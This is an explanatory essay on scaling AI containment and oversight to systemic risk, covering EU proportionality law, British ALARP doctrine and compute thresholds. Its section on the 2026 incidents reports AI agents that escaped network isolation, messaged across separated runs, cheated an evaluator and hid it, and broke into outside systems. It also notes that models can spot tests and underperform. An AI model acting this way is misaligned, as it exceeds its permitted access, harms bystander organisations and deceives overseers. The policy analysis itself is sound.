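# Matching AI Containment and Oversight to Systemic Risk Without Stifling Innovation

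## The problem of matching AI controls to AI risks

Governments and companies control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting what a system can reach and who can obtain it, and by making sure that people can see and change what developers and their systems are doing. These controls take time and money, and sometimes stop useful work along with dangerous work. How strict they should be depends on how much harm a system could do and how much the controls would keep people from discovering or building. Nobody can yet measure the harm well, and the lost discoveries and products are even harder to measure. Governments took up the question together in 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. It became more pressing in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, disclosed that models under test had entered the computer systems of outside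 organisations.

### Basic terms

Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach and who can obtain it. A developer can contain a model by cutting it off from the internet during a test, guarding its weights (the numbers it learned in training, which are needed to run a copy) against theft, selling access only to vetted customers, or releasing it in stages.

Oversight is the ability of people and institutions to see, challenge and change what developers and their systems do. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) defines "control" in nearly the same way and divides it into two kinds. Technical control means that someone can monitor or stop a system. Institutional control means that an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A laboratory can have technical control without institutional control if its off switch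 works but nobody is in a position to use it.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples as of March 2025, but newer models are now much more capable than either. A rule for "frontier models" therefore applies to different models each year, even if nobody amends it.

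Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, often before public release and sometimes without one. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says open weights benefit research and business, particularly for people with few resources. But the developer cannot recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring it. A rule that takes effect at release does not cover internal deployment, and release is the last chance to reconsider making a model's weights public.

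### Two meanings of systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" came into AI law from finance, and its meaning changed. In finance, it concerns connections, which matter more than the size or sophistication of the first bank to fail. When that bank fails, its creditors take losses, some of them may fail too, and depositors elsewhere may start to withdraw their money. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the idea through several definitions. Kaufman and Scott defined it as the risk of a breakdown in an entire system rather than in its parts. After the 2008 crisis, Schwarcz emphasized how one event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

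The EU's AI Act attributes systemic risk to the model itself. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. Only the definition's closing words, about effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain", resemble the financial meaning of systemic risk. But those effects spread from a developer to the businesses that build on its model, whereas a banking crisis also spreads between institutions of the same kind.

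A thousand lenders might all use the same middling model to assess borrowers, and so misjudge the same people. A financial regulator would recognise this pattern at once, but it fits the Act's definition of systemic risk badly because the harm is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. A frontier model that gives one person serious help with a biological weapon fits the definition well, even though no chain of institutions has to fail for the harm to occur.

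Hacker and colleagues conclude that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk is too narrow. They would judge a risk by its scale, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it is irreversible, and whether complex connections let it cascade. They warn that the present approach could overlook small systems embedded in critical infrastructure while catching large models that few institutions depend on. Their criticism of the definition is sound, but the rest of the Act is somewhat broader. *Recital 110*, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, lists disruption of critical sectors and the spread of false or discriminatory content as examples, and describes the risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capability. The Act also has separate requirements for high-risk uses of AI.

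The *International AI Safety Report* uses "systemic risks" in a third sense, to mean effects on jobs and on human autonomy, and puts cyberattacks and loss of control under other headings. For decisions about containing a particular model, the Act's meaning is the most useful of the three because it identifies a developer who can act. The financial meaning still matters because a well-contained model can still do widespread damage once enough institutions depend on it.

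### Two errors and who pays for them

Controls can be too weak for the danger or too heavy for it, and different people pay for each mistake.

When controls are too weak, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the organisation whose systems an AI agent enters or the patients of a hospital that a cyberattack shuts down. The developer keeps the gains from moving quickly but bears only the losses for which the law holds it liable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study of American strategy, describes what could follow if AI that transforms the economy arrives in the early 2030s and the United States is unprepared: dangerous capabilities in use without safeguards, failures in high-stakes settings, hurried and chaotic regulation, and lost ground to better-organised nations.

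The same study is equally specific about the harms of overly restrictive controls. Large companies absorb compliance costs more easily than startups do, and barriers to open-source development leave power with a few laboratories. Badly designed limits can severely weaken the defensive use of AI, and some research never begins. The people who lose most from this missing research, such as patients who needed a drug that nobody developed, don't know what they have lost. Established developers may benefit from the restrictions.

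The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) draws on OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. The committee calculates that this is worth up to £38 billion in extra output annually. These figures cover everything AI might contribute, and any control short of a ban would forfeit at most part of it. The MPs also argue that weak controls hold back adoption, because people and businesses will not take up AI they distrust, and that recent incidents have damaged trust. If they are right, the trade-off between safety and growth is less steep than it looks, though nobody has a good measure of how much a given safety rule increases adoption.

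The two errors are not equally serious, but the difference is easy to overstate. According to the forecasting study, if transformative AI does not come until 2050, a country that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for testing facilities, trained people and monitoring, all of which remain useful. That is a good argument for building the capacity to test and monitor AI. It is a much weaker argument for prohibitions, because their harm grows every year they stay in force.

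The right response to an AI risk depends on how quickly harm could occur as well as how large it could be. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) bases the response partly on the intervention window, which is how long people have to act before the damage is done. Where harm could be widespread but builds up gradually, it prioritizes long-term monitoring and timely adjustment. This implies that where harm could be widespread and sudden, monitoring alone is not enough and controls have to be in place beforehand. Risks also move between these categories, since deeper integration of AI into critical systems can shorten the window and better safeguards can return a risk to routine management.

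### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in deciding when to set AI controls. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence so they can match controls to the danger, the harm may come first.

Evidence about AI risks lags behind the technology for several reasons. Capabilities change within months, while their effects on society take longer to appear and even longer to study. Developers have commercial reasons not to share what they know. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards, and they have become less trustworthy because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

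The report, published in February 2026, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, by which it meant AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Seven months later, a UN panel that Bengio co-chairs found that the main risk factors for loss of control had come together in a real system. The two findings are compatible because people did regain control. But assessments like this can age quickly, and a legislator who had taken the first as permission to wait a year would have had reason to regret it by September.

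Bommasani and colleagues, writing for California's governor, cite the early internet as a case where decisions about design and governance shaped the network long after anyone could easily revisit them. A bad early rule can persist, but so can the habits and investments that develop where there is no rule. They respond partly by counting more things as evidence, including simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, so that policymakers need not wait for observed harm. They also favour rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure, outside evaluation and reporting of harmful events. These measures considerably ease the choice between regulating early and waiting, but they don't remove the dilemma, because an open-weight model can't be recalled after someone reports an incident.

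### The incidents of 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) bypassed network restrictions during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Agents in runs that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to conceal the cheating, and broke into some of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. No human directed the individual steps.

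Both containment and oversight failed here. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face disclosed that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no evidence of changes to its public models.

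OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports the first results, from more than 141,000 test transcripts. Three Claude models had accessed or interacted with the systems of three real organisations during exercises whose instructions told the models that everything was simulated. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm, but two of the three organisations were unaware of the incidents until the company told them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case that the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

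The UN panel, 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, published its brief on the OpenAI case on 21 September. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to dependably steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. Bengio named three conditions for this: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. All three were present, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people will keep control of more capable agents, which may understand safeguards and plan around them. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations, but it reviewed practices from aviation,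 nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and sidelines ordinary corporate liability. They have a point about emphasis, but in its own press release the panel gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default interpretation and the immediate lesson, and only then raises the graver worry about how developers train agents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic likewise blames its incidents on both a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This matters for policy because better-run test environments would deal with the security failure but would not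 change the models' dispositions.

### The main positions

Some people want to stop, or at least slow, the most advanced AI development. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues for urgency in *'Warning shots' for AI* because it thinks loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. Responses to the incidents include a bill from the US senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. Industry leaders have asked for something milder. Rosenbacke and colleagues record that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their most advanced models more capable, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

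Supporters of slowing AI development argue that the first serious failure might be irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from it, and that a laboratory that pauses alone loses its place without making the world much safer. Competition is also the main practical obstacle to slowing down. Amodei considers higher forms of global agreement unlikely, and thinks that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. The losses from a ban are also certain, while experts disagree widely about the probability of the harm it is meant to prevent. Supporters of a ban reply that large losses are justified to avoid even a small chance of permanent disaster.

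A second group, which includes the Commons committee, would let development continue under duties that grow with the danger. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to examine models, verify safety claims independently and halt deployment. It also noted that the country's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation from the companies it tests. Bommasani and colleagues, whose motto is "trust but verify", are close to this view, which also resembles the lawyers' three-step test of proportionality. The approach is attractive because weak models would face lighter duties than strong ones. But somebody has to measure the danger in order to grade the duties, and the evidence is poorest on how to measure it.

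Others would regulate how people use AI and leave model development mostly to existing law. Harm usually occurs in a particular use, such as in a hospital or a bank, where a regulator with relevant experience may already be at work. Bommasani and colleagues themselves note that existing authorities could handle some of the problems that incident reporting reveals without new AI-specific powers. Some who take this position want to spare developers the costs of premature rules, while Tucker and colleagues, who also rely on established law, want companies held liable under the same rules as everyone else.

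Liability is familiar, and the threat of it can change behaviour before anything goes wrong. But compensation comes after the harm and is worth little if the harm is catastrophic. The incidents of 2026 also pose a problem for this position, because they happened in testing, before any customer had put the models to a use that a sectoral regulator could inspect. Laws against computer intrusion already cover the kind of act involved, but it is much less clear whom they hold responsible when no human directed the steps.

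## The legal test of proportionality applied to AI

European courts have a settled test, proportionality, for deciding whether a public authority has restricted people more than it should. Prussian administrative judges developed it in the late nineteenth century to limit police powers. It is now a general principle of EU law and binds the European Commission when it enforces the AI Act. The idea that duties should grow with the danger is therefore already part of European law, and a developer who thinks a duty is excessive can argue that before a judge.

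### Suitability, necessity and balance

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) explains the three steps of the test for non-lawyers. A measure is suitable if it consistently serves a legitimate aim to at least some minimum degree. It is necessary if no less restrictive measure would work equally well. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

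Suppose a regulator orders developers to disconnect every model from the internet during cybersecurity tests. The order is suitable, because a disconnected model cannot break into another company's systems. It is not necessary if a filtered connection would protect outsiders just as well and allow more realistic tests. If no filter is good enough, the order is necessary, and a developer can object only at the balancing step, by arguing that disconnection spoils the tests so badly that society loses more than it gains.

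The necessity test is a weaker restraint than it sounds because it rules out a measure only when a less restrictive one would work equally well. A filter that stops nine in ten break-ins at a hundredth of the cost does not make a disconnection order unnecessary, because disconnection stops all of them. A regulator who aims for very high protection can therefore show that a very heavy measure is necessary. The level of protection itself is open to question only at the balancing step, which is the hardest to apply because it requires weighing unlike things.

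### How much discretion the courts allow

The EU General Court's judgment in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) is a good guide to how strictly judges apply the test. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These platforms must assess the systemic risks they create, pay for independent audits, open some of their data to researchers and pay the Commission a supervisory fee. Amazon argued that the duties infringed its freedom to conduct a business. The court agreed that they interfered with that freedom but found the interference justified, and dismissed the case.

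Amazon relied in part on the financial meaning of systemic risk. It argued that marketplaces do not depend on one another as banks do, so trouble could not spread between them. The judges replied that the law concerns risks to society as a whole, which a single platform can create if enough people use it. The term has a similar meaning in the AI Act, so the same argument would probably fail for an AI developer.

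The judges were also more deferential than one would expect from the three-step formula. When legislators make political, economic and social choices based on complex evidence, a court will overturn a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". It will not do so just because a milder option exists. The court still examined Amazon's alternatives and found that they would serve the law's aims less well. For example, designating platforms case by case would take longer and use up staff the Commission needed for other work. Amazon also argued that the Commission had underestimated the costs, but the court said that even if this were true, it would not by itself make the law manifestly disproportionate. Amazon told European Newsroom that it intended to appeal.

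Amazon challenged a law, whereas most disputes over AI testing will probably concern an official's order to one company. Regulators have discretion over such orders too. Mougan and colleagues trace this discretion to a 1991 case, *TU München*, in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission needs room for its own judgment in complex technical matters. The Commission still lost, because it had not examined the facts carefully, heard the importer or given adequate reasons. Judges will therefore check that a regulator did the scientific work, though they will not redo it themselves. An order to run an expensive test is much more likely to survive a court challenge if the regulator has recorded which cheaper tests it considered and why they fell short.

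### Criteria for AI evaluations

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models' systemic risks. Mougan and colleagues found no scientifically grounded way to decide how much testing is enough, and proposed the beginnings of one. Half of the 22 authors work for the European Commission, in its AI Office or its Joint Research Centre. The Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) states that they wrote in a personal capacity and that their paper does not commit the AI Office. Their paper is still a fair indication of how people close to enforcement think about the problem.

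The paper measures the effectiveness of an evaluation by how much it reveals about the risk in question. To be suitable, an evaluation should be realistic, which for a cyberattack means noisy inputs and incomplete information. It should be sensitive enough to register a real change in ability, so a test that every new model passes, or that every model fails, is of little use. It should be specific to the risk, for example by testing skills that an attacker would need. It should also be rigorous by the standards of measurement science. These are all matters of degree, and the paper leaves the minimum to be settled case by case.

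The necessity test requires comparing burdens. The burdens of an evaluation are the money, computing power and staff time needed to develop and run it, and the intrusion it involves, such as access to sensitive parts of a model or disruption of a service that customers are using.

The paper combines these ideas in a graph of effectiveness against burden. Each evaluation method is a curve, and each point on it is one version of the method, perhaps with more test questions or better software tools for the model. A horizontal line would mark the minimum effectiveness for suitability. Above that line, a point can be ruled out if another evaluation provides at least as much information with less burden. The remaining points form the Pareto frontier, along which getting more information means accepting more burden. An evaluation is necessary, in the legal sense, if it lies on the frontier, and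 balancing means choosing a point there.

The authors try this out on one risk, that a malicious person uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing methods:

- HonestCyberEval shows the model the stretch of code where researchers have planted a flaw. It is cheap and self-contained. A model that fails even with this much help is unlikely to be dangerous, but success shows little, because real attackers get no such hints.
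- BountyBench comes closer to the way security experts work and covers more stages of an attack. Someone has to set up and coordinate several systems to run it.
- CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws from discovery through to exploitation, which makes its results statistically stronger. It appears to be the most expensive of the three.

Each method has versions that lie on the frontier, so the necessity step eliminates none of them. The choice is left to the balancing step, which would consider the model's likely risk, confidence in that estimate, and the provider's size and capacity. The paper suggests starting with the cheap method and moving to the costlier ones if there are signs of higher risk. But it offers no metric for the choice, which it calls a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". The framework is therefore better at ruling out wasteful tests than at determining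 how much testing a model needs.

The incidents of 2026 raise two further difficulties. First, the paper counts burdens on the provider, its infrastructure and its users, but it should also count the danger that realistic cyber evaluations can pose to bystanders. Second, if testing starts with easy tests, a low score rules out danger only if the model performed as well as it could. Before a regulator takes such a score as reassurance, it needs some evidence that the model did not recognise the test and underperform.

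### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. A regulator wants to know whether a new model could guide an unskilled attacker through shutting down a city's water supply. The regulator can require a written quiz, an exercise in which contractors play the attackers, or an automated simulation of a waterworks. Suppose all three produce equally few false alarms, and the regulator measures the effectiveness of each by how many of 100 dangerous models it would detect.

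| Evaluation | Cost | Dangerous models detected, out of 100 | Suitable (at least 50)? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | $50,000 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor exercise | $2 million | 80 | Yes | No |
| Simulation | $800,000 | 85 | Yes | Yes |

All three are suitable, since each detects more than the minimum of 50. The contractor exercise fails on necessity because the simulation detects more dangerous models for less than half the money, and so dominates it on the graph. The quiz and the simulation are both on the frontier, as neither beats the other on both detection and cost.

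The regulator has to weigh the simulation's extra $750,000 cost against its added benefit. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 2% chance that the model has the dangerous ability, and that releasing such a model undetected would do $400 million of harm on average. The simulation would catch 25 more dangerous models in every 100 than the quiz, so its advantage is worth 0.02 × 0.25 × $400 million, or $2 million, which justifies the extra cost. If the chance is only 0.2%, the advantage is worth $200,000 and the quiz is the better choice. The advantage equals the extra cost at 0.75%. At 0.5%, the extra cost is somewhat higher than the advantage, but a regulator could still defend the simulation in court, because the legal question is whether the burden clearly outweighs the benefit.

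With these numbers, it would be a mistake to run the simulation only on models that the quiz flags, because the quiz misses 40 of every 100 dangerous models and the regulator would never look at those again. A screening test has to be so easy that nearly every dangerous model succeeds at it, even if many harmless ones do too. HonestCyberEval is closer to this kind of test.

The example also simplifies by measuring every burden in dollars. If the simulation required the developer to give outsiders a copy of the model's weights, while the contractors needed only ordinary access, the contractor exercise would be worse on cost and detection but better on security. It would no longer be dominated, and the regulator would have to weigh three candidates instead of two.

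### Cost-benefit analysis and precaution

The balancing in the example was ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which converts gains and losses into money and supports a measure only if the gains are larger. This usefully makes people write down their assumptions, so that others can dispute the 2% or the $400 million. But it gives no special weight to safety, and a total in dollars does not show whether the people who bear the risk also receive the benefit. It also requires a probability.

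The precautionary principle permits an authority to act against a serious possible harm before scientists have established how likely the harm is, or even that it will occur. The principle is binding in EU law, and its official form is fairly mild. The Commission's 2000 communication on the principle says that precautionary measures should be proportionate, rest on an examination of costs and benefits, and remain open to review as the science develops.

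Mougan and colleagues use precaution in this mild sense. They argue that testing until one is adequately confident in the risk estimate should carry considerable weight in the balance. Doubt about a model then becomes a reason to evaluate it again, whereas comparing only known drawbacks and benefits might ignore that doubt. This does not settle what to do if doubt remains after all available tests, which is the more likely outcome for frontier models.

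### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law, by contrast, puts the burden of proof on the company. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which safety specialists usually call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, written for inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes the meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. The dispute was over whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The judges weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and the owner could escape the duty only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them.

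Under ALARP, a company must adopt a safeguard unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate, so a safeguard can be compulsory even when an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it because its costs exceed its benefits. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. There is no formula for the cases in between, but the bigger the risk, the further the costs must exceed the benefits before a company can refuse a safeguard.

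Like British law, EU proportionality lets costs somewhat exceed benefits, as the water example showed. European judges allow this out of respect for the authority that made the decision, whereas British law allows it because it presumes in favour of safety. The British presumption applies to a company's own decisions before any regulator has acted. Under an ALARP duty, an AI developer that knew of an affordable safeguard would therefore have to use it or justify leaving it out, even if no official had heard of the safeguard.

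In practice, British inspectors usually compare a company's safeguards with recognised good practice rather than calculating anything. Inspectors and companies go back to first principles only where no such practice exists, as with a new technology, and frontier AI is largely in that position. HSE also warns its staff that a precaution does not become a legal requirement merely because a few employers have adopted it. By the same reasoning, one laboratory's unusually strict safety framework would not bind its competitors until a regulator recognised it as good practice, and the laboratory itself could return to the accepted standard.

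Mougan and colleagues would weigh an evaluation's burden against the provider's size and capacity, whereas Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), holds every operator to the same standard and does not consider whether a company can afford a safeguard. Both positions make sense if they apply to different decisions. A startup with a modestly capable model may reasonably get a cheaper test. But once there is good evidence that its model is dangerous, the startup should meet the same standard as a larger company, because its small size does not protect the public.

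#### Limits of tolerable risk

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) also sets numerical limits for tolerable risk. It treats an annual risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. It regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable, and inspectors will not press for further reductions. The ALARP duty matters mainly between these limits. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report to the British prime minister, describes how the nuclear industry has also quantified "gross" disproportion. For an installation at the upper limit, the operator may refuse a safeguard only if it costs at least ten times its benefit. At the lower limit the factor is one, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

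Such seemingly objective limits can become stricter without anyone deciding that they should. ONR derived its target for public radiation exposure, 0.02 millisieverts a year, by dividing the 1-in-a-million annual risk by an estimated 5% risk of death per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and one transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. Fingleton also found that the regulator lowered some dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, not because radiation had turned out to be more harmful. Defenders of the targets say inspectors use them only to decide when to stop asking for more, but Fingleton replies that companies and regulators treat them as goals.

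Another problem with applying these numbers to AI is that they don't show whether deaths would happen separately or all at once. In a country of 70 million people, an annual risk of 1 in a million to each individual could mean about 70 separate deaths a year, or a one-in-a-million chance each year that everybody dies at once. The risk to any one person is the same, but few people would call the second case broadly acceptable. HSE's framework allows for this by including "societal concerns" alongside individual risk. A limit for frontier models would have to do the same, because the harms that worry people most would affect many people at once.

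The meaning of "gross disproportion" is unsettled. In 2011 Lord Mance, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, called it "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, and lawyers disagree about whether the remark is binding. Fingleton recommended replacing gross disproportion with a plain test of proportionality. The government accepted his recommendations in March 2026, and according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, it will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. Applying ALARP to AI would therefore mean borrowing a test that the UK, where it originated, is revising, largely on the grounds that it has made building too expensive.

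#### Reading the AI Act as an ALARP law

Some legal scholars already read the AI Act in these terms. On their reading, the practices it bans, such as social scoring, are the unacceptable risks. High-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid, are tolerable once the provider has reduced the risk as far as is reasonable. Most other AI is broadly acceptable and needs little or no supervision. Because the Act refers to the "state of the art", a residual risk that is acceptable today may become unacceptable when someone invents a better safeguard.

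Reading the EU AI Act in terms of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") helps make sense of a law that requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without giving a figure, but it does not fit the text exactly. Article 9 tells providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. In *Edwards* the judges said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible", and the difference is cost. An ALARP reading therefore adds cost to a sentence that does not mention it, although the Act's explanatory recitals call for measures to be proportionate. Article 9 applies to high-risk uses, while providers of frontier models have a separate duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The analogy with workplace safety is weaker for that duty because so little is known about how likely the harms are.

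### Vast harm and unknown probability

Suppose a control costs $50 million and guards against a disaster that would cost $100 billion. Cutting the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points would prevent an expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) of $100 million, twice the control's cost, while a cut of 0.01 points would prevent only $10 million, less than the control costs. The control breaks even at a cut of 0.05 points, or one chance in 2,000.

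Nobody can estimate the effect of an AI control that precisely. Nuclear engineers can calculate the probability of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves that have been in service for decades. There is no comparable record of how often frontier models evade their monitors, and the models change every few months. Two competent analysts could easily put the effect of the same control at 0.1 and 0.01 points. The control would then pass a cost-benefit test under one estimate and fail it under the other, with no evidence to show which estimate was right.

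One reply is that irreversible harm justifies a margin of safety. A government can usually repeal an unnecessary control but cannot undo a disaster, so it is reasonable to spend more on protection than the expected loss it prevents. The British nuclear industry's factor of ten is one such margin. With that factor, the $50 million control would be compulsory even if it cut the chance of disaster by only 0.01 points, because its cost would be only five times its benefit. The operator could refuse it only if it cut the chance by less than 0.005 points.

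The objection is that such a margin can justify almost any control. If the loss is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the same control pays for itself if it cuts the chance of disaster by one in two million. With a margin of ten, one in twenty million is enough. No test could refute a claim about a probability that small, so anyone could defend a control by describing a large enough catastrophe. Opponents can use the same reasoning against the control, by describing a pandemic that a delayed AI system would have stopped.

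British conservation law shows how far precaution can go without an effective balancing step. Developers near protected sites must show beyond reasonable scientific doubt that their projects will not harm those sites. According to Fingleton, this requirement led the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station to spend £700 million on protecting fish. Modelling by the developer, EDF, suggests that the equipment will save one salmon about every twelve years, along with up to several hundred fish of other species each year. Fingleton's job was to make nuclear power cheaper and faster to build, and he chose a striking case. Some of the environmental groups he consulted reject any such comparison of cost and benefit because they do not think anyone can put a price on a species. Even so, the £700 million could probably have done more for fish elsewhere.

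The objection is strong against an unlimited margin but much weaker against one that a regulator fixes in advance, because a control can fail a tenfold test and people can argue openly about whether ten is the right number. The suitability and necessity tests also help, since neither depends on how likely the disaster is. A control that does not reduce the risk fails the suitability test however large the catastrophe, and one that costs ten times as much as an equally effective alternative fails the necessity test. Regulators can apply both tests by measuring something easier than the chance of disaster, such as how often a model gets past a particular safeguard in testing. They can therefore reject many bad controls while experts still disagree about the odds.

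Fingleton thinks ministers should decide how much nuclear risk is tolerable, because the decision depends on what society values, and that regulators should then apply it. 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026) warns that treating caution as inefficiency shifts the baseline for judging proportionality, and that political direction could compromise regulators whose independence is meant to protect safety. The AI Act sets no numerical limit for systemic risk, so developers and the Commission officials who review their work are largely left to decide how much is tolerable.

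## Which developers and models the rules cover

Most AI developers will never have to decide how much systemic risk is tolerable, because the strictest rules do not apply to them. These rules cover a developer only when its model or business passes some threshold, so the choice of threshold does much to keep the rules proportionate before anyone tests a model or weighs a burden. A student who trains a small language model, for example, owes the regulator nothing, and the regulator does not have to assess the model to establish that. Later steps can only partly correct a badly placed threshold, because weighing burdens against risks can lighten the duties on a harmless model that the law covers but cannot impose duties on a dangerous model that it does not cover.

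A good threshold is hard to game, closely related to risk, and measurable early, ideally before training starts, so that developers have time to plan for their duties. These qualities conflict because a model's capabilities are the best guide to its danger, but nobody knows them for certain until late. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and advise policymakers to decide what a rule is for before choosing its threshold. A rule against biological weapons, for example, would need a different threshold from a rule to protect public debate.

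### The present thresholds

The EU and three American states all use training compute to help determine which developers and models their rules cover. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a critique for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The EU can also directly designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules.

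California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model must make some basic disclosures. The strictest duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

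New York's governor signed the first version of the state's law in December 2025. It had a floor of $100 million in computing costs and covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs. Amendments replaced both features with California's language, and the governor signed them on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has California's two thresholds and exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

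The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses the same numbers. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of the duties begin a year later.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Training compute | Revenue test for the strictest duties |
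|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties apply since August 2025 | Over 10^25 FLOP, rebuttable | None |
| California SB 53 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, many duties in 2028 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year |

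None of the state laws lets a developer show that it should not be covered, or lets an official add a smaller model by name. The Trump administration wants a light federal law that would override the state laws, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them. But a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, uses California's definition of a frontier model, so the state laws' threshold could survive even if Congress overrides them.

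### Calculating training compute

The standard estimate is a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

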